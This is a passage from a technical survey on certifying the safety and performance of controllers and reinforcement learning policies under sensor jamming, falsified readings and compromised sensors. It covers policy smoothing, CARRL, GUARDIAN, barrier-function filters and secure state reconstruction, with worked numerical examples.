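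In a numerical example with two state variables, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.032 for a standard controller, so the guarantee covers jamming for at most about 3 percent of the time. If outages start once a second on average and the controller retries every 0.01 seconds, the delay term takes up 1 percentage point of that limit and leaves 2.2 percent for the jamming itself. If the controller retries only every 0.1 seconds, the condition fails for any attack with outages that frequent. A second controller raises the limit to about 10 percent, and in a simulation it withstood random outages that covered about 42 percent of the time. De Persis and Tesi conclude that the bound is conservative, although random outages are an easier test than outages chosen by an attacker.

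The guarantee holds under a bounded disturbance, which in the model includes sensor noise, so it can cover small persistent errors and lost messages together. Without any disturbance, the theorem allows outages to keep getting longer without limit, provided their share of the total time stays small, because the state is closer to the target each time one begins. If there is a disturbance and the plant is unstable, no message schedule can keep the state bounded through outages of unlimited length.

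### Checking every pattern of losses

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *SAW*, present a tool that checks weakly-hard rules for nonlinear plants and proves safety for all time. It applies zero action at each bad step. The tool divides the safe states into cells and computes two reachable sets for each cell, one for a step with the normal action and one for a step without it. These sets show which cells can follow which. The tool then makes two checks:

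1. It keeps a cell only if every pattern of K steps with at most m bad ones stays within the safe states.
2. It removes any cell from which K such steps can lead to a cell that has already been removed, and repeats this until nothing changes.

A system that starts in any remaining cell stays safe forever, because after every K steps it is in a remaining cell again. Suppose the scalar loop has a safety limit of 3 and loses at most two readings in any five. Two losses at the start multiply the state by 1.21, so the first check allows starting states up to 2.48. Five steps with two losses multiply the state by 0.15, so the next block of five starts well inside that range.

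SAW verified the chosen starting states on all six of its benchmarks, taking from 5 seconds to 12.5 minutes. An earlier method by the same group, which reduced the state to a single number, verified none of them. All six plants have one or two state variables. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and coarse cells can make the proof fail. One benchmark needed more than 15 divisions per variable.

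Some recent work assumes that packet losses are random. In *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026), the controller sends a packet containing the next h actions, and a buffer at the plant supplies them when later packets are lost. The safety guarantee is a probability, calculated assuming that each packet is lost independently. If one packet in ten is lost, the chance of losing five given packets in a row is 1 in 100,000. The guarantee does not apply to a jammer who can block five packets in a row, because they can do so whenever it would cause the most damage.

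### Conventional and learned controllers

None of these timing results has been demonstrated on a neural network. De Persis and Tesi's 2013 and 2015 theorems assume a linear plant and a linear controller. Their 2014 paper, *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service*, extends the approach to nonlinear plants but still uses conventional controllers. SAW's benchmarks use hand-written linear or polynomial formulas, and Akbarzadeh and colleagues compute a controller for plants with polynomial equations.

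The arguments themselves do not depend on where the controller came from. A learned controller with a verified Lyapunov function already has a proved rate of decay, V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)), with κ as in the earlier Lyapunov condition. A verifier could also look for the smallest μ such that V grows by a factor of at most 1 + μ when the action is zero. The state would then converge if the share of lost readings stayed below

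ln(1/(1 − κ)) / [ln(1/(1 − κ)) + ln(1 + μ)].

Both rates hold only inside the certified region, so the proof would also have to limit how many readings in a row can be attacked. With μ = 0.1, for example, if V starts at half the region's outer level, the controller can lose seven readings in a row without the state leaving the region, but not eight. SAW could likewise take its reachable sets from a neural network verifier, and a set for false readings within ε could replace the one for lost readings.

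### False readings compared with lost ones

In the scalar loop, a lost reading takes the state from |x| to 1.1|x|, while the worst false reading of size ε takes it to 0.5|x| + 0.6ε. The two are equal at |x| = ε, so the false reading does more damage only when the state is within ε of the target. At the target itself, a lost reading has no effect because zero is the correct action there, but a false reading moves the state by 0.6ε.

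This comparison holds ε fixed. If an attacker's errors can be as large as the state, the attacker can report zero, which causes the same action as a lost reading, and so can do everything a jammer can and more. A controller can also usually tell when a reading is missing, and can then retry, use stored actions or switch to a fallback. De Persis and Tesi's faster retries depend on an acknowledgement that the message arrived. The controller gets no such warning from a false reading within the normal range.

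### Tuning for one attack can weaken another

The best controller depends on which of these attacks the designer expects. For the policy u = −ky, the scalar loop becomes x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)x(t) − kw(t). For three values of the gain k, the table gives the largest deviation in multiples of ε and the share of readings the loop can lose if the controller applies u = 0 whenever a reading is missing.

| Gain k | One isolated error | One step in four | Every second step | Every step | Readings it can lose |
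|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 88% |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | any share below 100% |

A gain of 1.1 cancels the whole deviation in one step, so errors never accumulate, but each false reading has its full effect. This gain is the best against a persistent attack but poor against an isolated error. If the attacker can falsify one reading in four, the best gain is about 0.3, which limits the deviation to 0.51ε. High gains are again better under jamming, because they correct more of the deviation with each reading that arrives. A certificate for one kind of attack is therefore little evidence of how well the controller suits another.

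### A budget for the whole episode

The usual limit on total error, as in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, is

√(|w(1)|² + |w(2)|² + …) ≤ B,

which is the finite-energy assumption of control theory applied to one episode. In the scalar loop, an attacker with this budget can move the state by at most 0.69B, and does so by doubling the error at each step up to the last. If the rule limits the plain sum of the error sizes to B instead, the best attack spends everything on one reading and moves the state by 0.6B.

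Errors of size ε at each of H steps use ε√H of the attacker's budget B, so a guarantee for B = 0.2 covers errors of 0.01 for at most 400 steps, or eight seconds at 50 steps per second.

### Adding noise to the readings on purpose

Guarantees for total budgets cover learned controllers, including large networks that read images, because they treat the policy and the plant as black boxes. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy sees it. This is a form of randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification. Unlike the averaging in *CROP*, policy smoothing uses one noisy copy of the reading at each step and certifies the outcome of the whole episode.

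The noise partly hides the attack. If B is small compared with σ, the policy sees almost the same mixture of readings with the attack as without it, so no outcome can become much more or less likely. Let p be the probability of some outcome, such as winning a game, when there is noise but no attack. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack with budget B its probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

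where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. An outcome with a probability of 90 percent keeps at least 78 percent when B is half of σ, 61 percent when B equals σ, and 24 percent when B is twice σ.

The method bounds the average reward by applying the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible reward and adding up the results. It estimates those probabilities from simulated episodes, so the certificate holds at a chosen confidence level.

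Smoothing with more noise gives a stronger guarantee but a worse controller, which is a bad trade-off in a simple loop. Noise with standard deviation σ on every reading gives the scalar state a standard deviation of 0.69σ. This equals the worst deviation an attacker with budget B = σ can cause, but the noise acts all the time. Smoothing makes more sense for a network that a small error can cause to fail completely, or for a plant with unknown equations.

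### Why an adaptive attacker complicates the proof

For a single image, the attacker chooses an error before the defender adds noise. The error shifts the distribution of the classifier's input by a fixed amount without changing its shape, and the standard proof compares the overlapping bell curves with and without the error. In a closed loop, the first action reveals something about the first noise sample. The attacker can use this information to choose the second error, perhaps spending the budget only in episodes where the noise has already pushed the policy towards a mistake. The readings from all steps together then no longer follow a shifted bell curve, so the standard proof does not apply.

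Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in three stages. They first show that an attacker gains nothing from acting at random, because some fixed set of choices does at least as much harm. They then show that using the whole budget cannot raise the guaranteed probability. Finally, they work backwards from the last step. Once the earlier history is fixed, the last two errors only shift a bell curve, and the worst case depends on the length of that shift but not its direction. The proof can therefore replace both errors with a single earlier error of the same total length. Repeating this moves the entire budget to the first reading, where the standard formula applies.

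The argument shows that no adaptive attack on any plant can break the bound calculated for that simple case, but it does not mean that a real attacker should strike first. Kumar and colleagues also show that the bound is tight by constructing a one-step task that reaches it. A better guarantee would have to use some knowledge of the plant or the policy.

*CROP* also includes a simpler reward bound for errors of up to ε at each of H steps. Wu and colleagues subtract √(2/π) × ε√H/σ times the range of possible rewards. With ε = 0.01, H = 200 and σ = 0.2, the subtraction is 56 percent of the range. For the same total budget, the formula of Kumar and colleagues subtracts at most 28 percent, and it also holds against an adaptive attacker.

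### Certified rewards in practice

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks, using 10,000 episodes for each certificate and 95 percent confidence. In Cartpole, the policy earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, for up to 200 steps. In Mountain Car, which has continuous actions, it earns one point for reaching the goal within 999 steps. The other two tasks were the video games Freeway, cut off after 250 steps, and Pong, shortened to one round of about 100 steps.

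On Cartpole and one-round Pong, when the attack budget was large enough, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an ordinary policy earned under attack. The attack used its budget only on steps where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. When the researchers adapted it to the smoothed policies, those policies earned much more than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. A smoothed policy is hard to attack because the attacker can't predict the next noise sample.

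The certificate was too weak to be useful for a full game of Pong, which ends when one player reaches 21 points. The formula has to allow for a plant in which one early error ruins everything that follows, but a lost point in Pong has little effect on the next one. To spoil every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A full game has at least 21 rounds, so keeping the same ratio B/σ would require about 4.6 times as much noise in each frame as for one round, and the policy cannot play with that much noise. Long-running controllers have the same problem.

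Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, calculate the average directly instead of one threshold at a time. They use a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An attack with a given budget can move the distribution of episodes only so far from the one without an attack. The method looks for the lowest average reward among all distributions within that distance. This search involves infinitely many unknowns, but an equivalent problem has only two, ν and η:

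maximise ν[η − E f*(η + d − J/ν)].

Here J is the total reward of an episode without an attack, E is the average over such episodes, d is the permitted distance, and f* is a function determined by the choice of divergence. Any ν > 0 and any η give a valid lower bound, so the program can use a small sample of episodes to choose them and then a larger sample to calculate the final bound.

Mu and colleagues report higher certified rewards than earlier methods, with less computation. With unlimited samples, the threshold method would already give the best bound the reward distribution alone can support, so the improvement must come from how the methods handle thresholds and sampling error. ReCePS also covers limits on the plain sum of the errors, and its calculation puts the whole budget on the first reading. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues justifies this for both kinds of budget, because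 a plain sum of at most B implies a root of summed squares of at most B.

### Training for bad outcomes

The risk-averse measure in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang's September 2026 extension of ReCePS, is

(1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)], with β < 0,

which is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times the variance. Suppose that one policy earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth, while another always earns 8.5. The first has the higher average, 9. With β = −0.2, however, its score is 7.5 and the second policy's is 8.5.

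Li, Panda and Xiang trained policies with different values of β and compared their certificates on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine maintenance problem, adding noise with σ of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified bound, even when the bound was on the plain average. In Lunar Lander, the bound rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The bounds for the other two tasks also rose and then fell.

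The two example policies help explain why. When B equals σ, the first policy's certified average is only 6.1, because the attack can turn many of its good episodes into bad ones. The second policy's stays at 8.5, apart from sampling error, because it has no bad episodes that the attack could make more common. A more cautious policy that always earns 6 would have a lower certificate than the second. In the maintenance problem, the policy repairs a machine once its measured wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, so a false reading is less likely to leave a worn machine running. Too much risk aversion leads to needless repairs, which cost more than they save.

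The Lunar Lander budgets go up to 1, or 20 times σ. Under the formula of Kumar and colleagues, an outcome with a probability of 99.97 percent without an attack is guaranteed a probability of only 0.5 percent at a budget of 0.3, so differences between policies at larger budgets have little practical value as guarantees. The method is also said to cover budgets based on higher powers than squares, but it still assumes that the attacker changes only the first reading, which is a real restriction for those budgets. With fourth powers, for instance, spreading the errors over 100 steps within the same budget makes the root of their summed squares about three times as large, so an attack over many steps can be stronger than the one the guarantee covers.

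### Reward and safety

A policy with a certified average of 180 points in Cartpole could drop the pole immediately in a tenth of all episodes, or drop it at step 180 in every episode. With a heavy penalty for crashes, the average does limit how often they happen. If a safe episode earns at most 200 points and one with a crash at most −800, a certified average of 150 means the probability of a crash is at most 5 percent.

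Policy smoothing can avoid this detour, since its formula applies to any outcome that an observer can check, including "no crash during the episode". If 10,000 simulated episodes with noise and no attack contain no crash, the probability of a safe episode is at least 99.97 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Under an attack with B equal to σ, the guarantee falls to 99.2 percent, and with B twice σ it falls to 92.4 percent, which allows up to one crash in 13 episodes. Simulating more episodes would improve these figures, but the guaranteed probability would stay below the 100 percent that a verifier establishes for every allowed error when it proves that a safe set is invariant.

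## Correcting unsafe actions while the system runs

A safety filter is a program that checks each action just before the plant receives it and replaces the action if it might be unsafe. The filter reads the same falsified sensors as the policy, but if no error exceeds ε, the true state must lie within ε of the reading. Filters usually compute this set of possible states and choose an action that is acceptable for all of them.

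Suppose that the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) must stay within |x| ≤ 1, that no action can exceed 0.3 and that ε = 0.1. A reading of 0.9 puts the true state between 0.8 and 1.0. Without control, the plant would move from 1.0 to 1.1, so u must be −0.1 or lower. The filter therefore leaves a proposed action of −0.2 unchanged but replaces a proposed 0.1 with −0.1, the nearest acceptable action.

Sometimes no action is acceptable. If ε = 0.95 and the reading is 0, the true state could be 0.95, which requires u ≤ −0.045, or −0.95, which requires u ≥ 0.045. An attacker can report 0 in both cases, so no controller can keep both states safe. For this plant, the problem arises once ε exceeds 0.91.

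As with reachable sets, a guarantee of this kind covers both persistent and intermittent attacks.

### Choosing by guaranteed value

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) introduced CARRL, which applies this procedure to a trained DQN. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's value over all the possible states and takes the action with the highest bound, rather than the one with the highest estimated value at the observed state.

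For example, suppose action A has a value of 10 at the observed state but anywhere from 2 to 12 across the possible states, while action B has a value of 8 at the observed state and a range of 6 to 9. The DQN takes A, and CARRL takes B. The upper bounds also limit how much value CARRL can lose by choosing B. The best action in the true state is worth at most 12 and B is worth at least 6, so the loss is at most 6.

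The bounds come from Fast-Lin, a close relative of CROWN, which finds a linear function a·s + b that never exceeds the network's output over the possible states s. Its lowest value is

a·y + b − Σ ε_i|a_i|,

where y is the reading and ε_i is the attack bound for sensor i, which can be zero for a protected sensor. On cart-pole, computing these bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. A slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99 percent of the time when ε was below 0.1 in a collision-avoidance task.

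An attack of size 0.075 on every cart-pole reading cut the DQN's average reward from 200, the maximum, to 105. CARRL restored the reward to 200 when set to allow for errors of up to 0.1. In Pong, the attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL did best when set to allow for a shift about as large as the real one. These attacks targeted the original DQN's choice of action, so an attacker who knew about CARRL might do more damage.

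CARRL's certificate concerns the network's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has produced the optimal value function. If every estimate is wrong by up to α, CARRL still chooses the same action, but the possible loss in the example rises from 6 to 6 + 2α. Nobody has proven a value of α for a typical trained network. CARRL can also choose the wrong action. If the network overestimates B by 5 and is right about A, B could be worth only 1, and A would have been the better choice.

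The problem is worse in unfamiliar states. In the collision-avoidance task, a vehicle steers past another moving agent on the way to a goal. When CARRL assumed very large errors, the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to cautious actions that led the vehicle into states that were unlike those in training and had unreliable value estimates.

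The network also learned its values from correct readings, so its estimate for an action is valid only if all later readings are correct. A persistent attack continues to falsify readings, and CARRL's certificate does not include the damage from those later false readings. WocaR's worst-attack critic is trained to include it, but provides only a learned estimate.

### GUARDIAN

A filter can use a value that measures safety directly and comes from the plant's equations. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, do this for systems in which a neural network estimates the state from an image or other sensor data. The attacker can change each sensor value by up to ε. At every step, the filter does the following:

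1. It uses CROWN to bound the estimator's output over every image within ε of the one received.
2. It widens those bounds by the estimator's largest error on unaltered images. The true state must lie in the resulting box.
3. It computes the worst-case value of the policy's proposed action over every state in the box and every allowed disturbance.
4. If that value is negative, it replaces the action with the one whose worst-case value is highest. Otherwise it leaves the action unchanged.

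The values come from a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation that the designer runs in advance. V(x) is zero or positive if a controller that knows the true state can keep the plant safe from x indefinitely. For a box X and a proposed action u, the filter computes

Φ(X, u) = min over s in X and d of V(f(s, u, d)),

where d is the disturbance.

This leaves a gap, because GUARDIAN cannot observe the true state. Every safe state in the box has some action that keeps it safe, but different states may need different actions, as 0.95 and −0.95 do in the scalar example. The safety theorem therefore assumes a shared safe direction, in which pushing harder never lowers V for any state in the box from which the plant could leave the safe region in one step. The strongest push in that direction is then at least as good for the true state as that state's own safe action.

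The replacement can therefore be safe even if its worst-case value is negative. In the scalar plant, suppose ε = 0.25 and the reading is 1.15, so the box runs from 0.9 to 1.4. The strongest push, −0.3, would move a state of 1.4 only to 1.24, which is outside the limit. But the plant has been safe until now, so the true state is at most 1, and the same push moves it to 0.8 or less.

The main experiment uses the runway task from the RoVer-CoRe study, with images of 8 by 16 pixels. An attack bounded by 0.021 per pixel steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft stayed on it with GUARDIAN. Each step took about 0.032 seconds to compute, which is within the controller's 0.1-second interval. Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the box of possible states extended past the runway's edge. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, and all 100,000 simulated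 trajectories consistent with the readings stayed on the runway. Those trajectories sampled the disturbances at random for one attacked run, so they illustrate the theorem but add little evidence about other attacks.

In a second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. A standard filter that treated the estimate as exact let the vehicle leave its permitted area, while GUARDIAN kept it inside. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, small errors in the distances could cause larger errors in the estimated position. GUARDIAN computed larger boxes in the affected areas and intervened more there.

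### What GUARDIAN assumes

With a single input, the shared direction is either up or down, and the strongest push in that direction is the most effective. With two inputs, such as steering and braking, the action with the best worst-case value may be worse for the true state than that state's own safe action. The landmark vehicle also has two inputs, but each controls an independent axis of motion, which is generally not true of a car.

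A designer can check the assumption of a shared safe direction in advance for states near the edge of the safe region. In the scalar plant, any state within 0.63 of the target stays safe for one more step whatever the action. States near the upper limit need a downward push and states near the lower limit need an upward one, so the assumption can fail only if the box extends more than 0.63 from the target on both sides.

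The theorem requires a limit on the estimator's error for every unaltered image the system might receive. Rober and colleagues leave this limit to be set in a calibration stage after training. If that stage relies on test images, the limit is not proved, as in the RoVer-CoRe study.

The theorem requires the box to be small enough. The size of the box depends on how sensitive the estimator is to the particular image, so the filter has to check this condition at every step. If the check fails, the theorem no longer guarantees safety, and the designer needs another fallback, such as stopping, which is possible for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight.

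The Hamilton-Jacobi grid also limits GUARDIAN to small plants unless it uses an approximate value function.

GUARDIAN builds each box from the current observation. Earlier readings could make the box smaller, because the plant's state can change only by a limited amount in one step. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that updates an interval for the true state by combining the previous interval with the plant's equations, bounds on the network's action and the new reading. The monitor confirms safety if the interval lies inside the safe range and otherwise leaves safety undetermined. It does not change the action, but a filter could use the same interval as its set of possible states.

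### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters avoid the grid by using a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. At each step, the action must satisfy

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x(t)),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The safety margin h can shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, so it never becomes negative. The filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition.

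For the upper limit in the scalar example, h = 1 − x, and with γ = 0.2 the condition becomes u ≤ 0.2 − 0.3x. If the reading may be wrong by ε, the filter has to allow for the highest possible state, which gives u ≤ 0.2 − 0.3(y + ε). For the lower limit, it has to allow for the lowest possible state, which gives u ≥ −0.2 − 0.3(y − ε). The two conditions conflict once ε exceeds 0.67, although a safe action exists for any ε up to 0.91. A barrier filter may therefore find no admissible action only because its condition limits the speed of approach to the boundary more than safety requires.

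Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the idea to nonlinear plants in continuous time. With a single input, the rate of change of h has the form a(x) + b(x)u, where a is the effect of the plant's own motion and b is the effect of each unit of action. An ordinary filter requires a + bu + α(h) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The measurement-robust version evaluates the left-hand side at the estimated state and demands an extra margin:

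a + bu + α(h) ≥ ε(K₁ + K₂|u|).

K₁ bounds how fast a + α(h) can change with the state, and K₂ does the same for b. The margin grows with the size of the action because the filter does not know exactly what the action will do in the true state. For instance, if b = 1 at the estimate and K₂ = 5, an error of 0.2 means the action might have no effect on h. In general, once εK₂ reaches |b|, a stronger action adds at least as much to the required margin as it contributes to safety. An admissible action then exists only if the plant's own motion already satisfies the condition. Motor limits rule out more actions.

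Designers often add a slack variable so that the controller keeps running when no action satisfies the safety condition. The variable lets the filter violate the condition, with a large penalty in the optimisation. The filter then always returns an action, but that action may be unsafe.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust one kept it inside. The results were similar when a model trained on 800 images estimated the pitch from a camera, although the largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 it was set to cover. Dean and colleagues also estimated K₁ and K₂ from a grid of sampled states, so these are not proven limits.

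Bounds based on K₁ and K₂ can be loose. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) instead enforces the barrier condition for every possible state. Each state gives an inequality c + bu ≥ 0 with its own coefficients c and b. An action u that satisfies two such inequalities also satisfies any weighted average of them. The filter can therefore replace an irregular set of coefficients with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, without excluding any admissible action.

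*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a robustness term that a designer can choose without knowing the size of the error. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts this kind of filter while the system runs to make it less conservative. According to Rober and colleagues, once the error is large enough, both methods guarantee only that the plant stays within an enlarged version of the safe set, so it may cross the original boundary.

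Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with these barrier filters on a plant with one state variable, which had to stay between −1 and 1. The sensor was far more vulnerable near the lower limit, where an error of 0.1 in the reading could shift the estimate by about 0.4, compared with less than 0.02 near the upper limit.

| Filter | Error of 0.1 in the reading | Error of 0.2 in the reading |
|---|---|---|
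| GUARDIAN | safe, cautious only near the lower limit | safe |
| Measurement-robust barrier | safe, more cautious than GUARDIAN | often no admissible action |
| Robust barrier | safe, equally cautious at both limits | guarantees only an enlarged set |
| Adaptive robust barrier | crossed the lower limit | guarantees only an enlarged set |

The comparison shows the advantage of computing the possible error separately for each reading. But the test favours GUARDIAN, because the plant has one variable and one input, and the researchers could prove the shared safe direction by hand. The barrier filters were also designed for estimation errors in general, not for attacks.

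### Attackers who control some of the sensors

A GPS spoofer can fake any position, so no useful error bound ε applies to that sensor. The controller has to narrow down the state using the other sensors. Secure state reconstruction does this for linear plants by assuming that at most s of the p sensors give false readings and finding every plausible state. A state is plausible if a single trajectory of the plant leads to it and matches the recorded readings of at least p − s sensors.

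If two states are both plausible, at least p − 2s sensors must agree with both. If any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same, so the controller can recover the true state exactly. With less redundancy, several states can remain plausible, and the controller cannot tell which is true.

The required redundancy is easiest to count by mode, where modes are the independent components of a linear plant's motion. If no two modes grow or decay at the same rate, what the controller can infer depends on how many sensors can observe each mode.

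| Sensors that observe each mode | What the controller can work out |
|---|---|
| At least 2s + 1 | the true state, by majority vote |
| At least s + 1 | a finite list that includes the true state |
| s or fewer for some mode | possibly infinitely many states |

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that a controller can remain safe without identifying the true state. Their filter applies the barrier condition to every plausible state. In their example, a vehicle moves in a plane and has two position sensors and two speed sensors for each axis. The attacker falsifies three of the eight sensors: one position sensor and one speed sensor on the first axis, and one position sensor on the second. The false readings follow a trajectory that the vehicle could have taken, so each axis has two plausible histories and the vehicle has four plausible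 states. The filter kept all four within the position and speed limits, so the vehicle was safe whichever state was true.

A designer can also choose safety limits that remain enforceable under attack. If an attacker falsifies one of the vehicle's two position sensors on an axis, their readings can disagree, and the two speed sensors cannot show which is correct. All four sensors provide information about speed, however, because it can be calculated from changes in the position readings. A speed limit is therefore enforceable against any attack on a single sensor, while a position limit may not be.

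The attacker in these proofs knows the plant and the defence and can inject errors of any size, but can only attack a fixed set of s sensors. The proofs also cover intermittent attacks on those sensors. If the attacker switches between sensors, every sensor attacked counts towards s.

### Avoiding the search over sensor subsets

If s of the p sensors give false readings, the direct way to find the plausible states is to test every group of p − s sensors that might be accurate. There are 56 such groups for 8 sensors with 3 false ones, and 125,970 for 20 sensors with 8 false ones. The problem is NP-hard in general, and a controller may have only milliseconds to solve it.

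*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by handling each mode separately. Every sensor that observes a mode votes for that mode's value. If at least q + 1 sensors observe each mode, the true value receives at least q + 1 − s votes, so the filter discards any value with fewer. It then takes the worst remaining value for each mode and adds up these values' contributions to the barrier condition.

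The filter adds the largest plausible contribution from each mode without checking whether those values can occur together, which saves time but makes it more conservative. Suppose that the only plausible pairs of contributions from two modes are 1 and 4, or 3 and 2. The total is 5 in both cases, but the filter uses 3 + 4 = 7. An optional refinement checks combinations for some of the modes, which gives a tighter bound but takes more computation.

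In one test, the attacker falsified 5 of 11 sensors on an unstable plant with four state variables. Nine sensors observed each mode, fewer than the 11 needed for a majority vote, so the true state could remain ambiguous. A value was kept only if at least four sensors agreed on it, so at most one false value per mode could remain. The remaining values could form up to 16 combinations, but the fast method had to examine at most eight values, two for each mode. Both the fast method and the exact filters kept the plant safe, but the fast method changed the proposed actions more.

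The guarantee requires that every mode be visible to at least s + 1 sensors and that an admissible action exist at every step. The test ensured the second condition by giving the plant a separate, unlimited input for each state variable. The theory also assumes that unattacked sensors are exact, and Tan and colleagues leave measurement noise to future work. The proposed action can come from any policy, including a neural network, but the experiments used simple preset signals as the proposed actions.

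### Nonlinear plants and learned barrier functions

*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to nonlinear robots with noisy sensors. The designer lists the possible attack patterns, each a set of sensors that the attacker might control. For each pattern, the controller runs an extended Kalman filter (a standard state estimator) that ignores the sensors in that set. It then looks for an action that satisfies the barrier condition for all the estimates.

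If no such action exists, the controller decides which estimates to drop. For each pair of patterns, it runs another estimator that ignores the suspect sensors in both. If one of the two patterns has occurred, this estimator uses only sensors that were not attacked, so an estimate that differs too much from its result is probably relying on false readings. If there is still no available action after dropping such estimates, the controller removes the remaining estimates that fit their own sensors' readings worst until there is one.

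The remaining sensors must therefore be able to track the state after the sensors in any two patterns are removed, which is the nonlinear counterpart of the 2s rule. The number of estimators also grows quickly. There are 462 ways to choose 5 of 11 sensors, and including them all as patterns would require 106,491 extra estimators, one for each pair of patterns.

The barrier function is a neural network trained to leave an admissible action available for every pattern. In one simulation, an attacker could spoof one of a mobile robot's two satellite-positioning sensors. A robot with an ordinary neural barrier function hit a pedestrian, but one with the fault-tolerant version avoided them and stayed on the road. The method also kept a spacecraft at a safe distance from a satellite, which the ordinary barrier function failed to do.

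The theorem guarantees safety with a chosen probability, because the Kalman filters' errors stay within their limits only with that probability. It also requires zero training loss as the spacing between training samples shrinks to zero. The spacecraft experiment used 4,096 samples for six state variables, or four values per variable, so training could easily have missed states between the samples where no admissible action exists. Applying a verifier to the trained barrier function, as Yang and colleagues do for Lyapunov functions, could check those states, but the published method does not include that step.

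## What robustness costs when attacks are rare or absent

A safety filter cannot distinguish false readings from true ones, so it also changes some actions when there is no attack. When CARRL allowed for very large errors, for example, its vehicle never reached the goal. Training against a persistent attack can have a similar effect, because the policy becomes cautious at every step. How much this reduces ordinary performance depends mainly on whether false readings can make states that need different actions look alike.

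### Two states that need different actions

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a robust policy must give up reward when attacks are rare or absent. At each step the plant is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whatever the policy did before. Action 1 earns one point in state 1, action 2 earns one point in state 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. The attacker can either leave the readings alone or swap them.

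| Policy | Points per step, correct readings | Points per step, swapped readings |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action that matches the reading | 1 | 0 |
| Take the other action | 0 | 1 |
| Always take action 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy whose action matches its sensor reading in a fraction p of steps earns p when the readings are correct and 1 − p when an attack swaps them. No policy can guarantee more than 0.5, and any policy that guarantees 0.5 earns only 0.5 when there is no attack.

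Whether a robust policy is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. If it scores c lower than the ordinary policy without an attack and b higher under attack, its average score is higher when the share of attacked episodes exceeds c/(c + b), which is one half when c and b are equal. By Nakanishi and colleagues' scores, the threshold for preferring VALT-EPS to plain SAC is 51 percent on HalfCheetah, while the threshold for VALT-SOFT on Walker2d is only 5 percent. These averages count a crash only as a low score, so a designer who fears crashes should accept the robust policy at much lower attack rates.

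For linear plants, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) bounds how much performance a controller designed for adversarial disturbances loses in ordinary operation. The loss is small if the controller can influence every mode of the plant well, and large if disturbances can easily excite one mode of the closed loop. When the controller must estimate the state from partial readings, poor control and poor sensing of a mode compound each other. In the scalar loop, robustness and ordinary performance hardly conflict, because the gain of 1.1 that is best against a persistent attack also removes deviations fastest when the readings are correct, though it requires larger actions.

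### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness rarely conflicts with attack-free performance in complex tasks. Their theorem covers policies that choose from a finite list of actions, and it assumes that, for every state, the best action stays the same at every reading within ε of that state. A policy that picks the best action for its reading then also picks the best action for the true state. No attack within ε can change its action, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack.

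Taken literally, the assumption almost never holds for a physical plant. Suppose steering left is best on one side of some position and steering right is best on the other. When the plant is just to the left of that position, a tiny sensor error can make it appear just to the right. The assumption therefore fails wherever the best action changes, and over a continuous range of states it can hold only if a single action is best everywhere. In Li and colleagues' example for a later theorem, a region of size 2ε stays vulnerable even as the error in the value estimates shrinks to zero.

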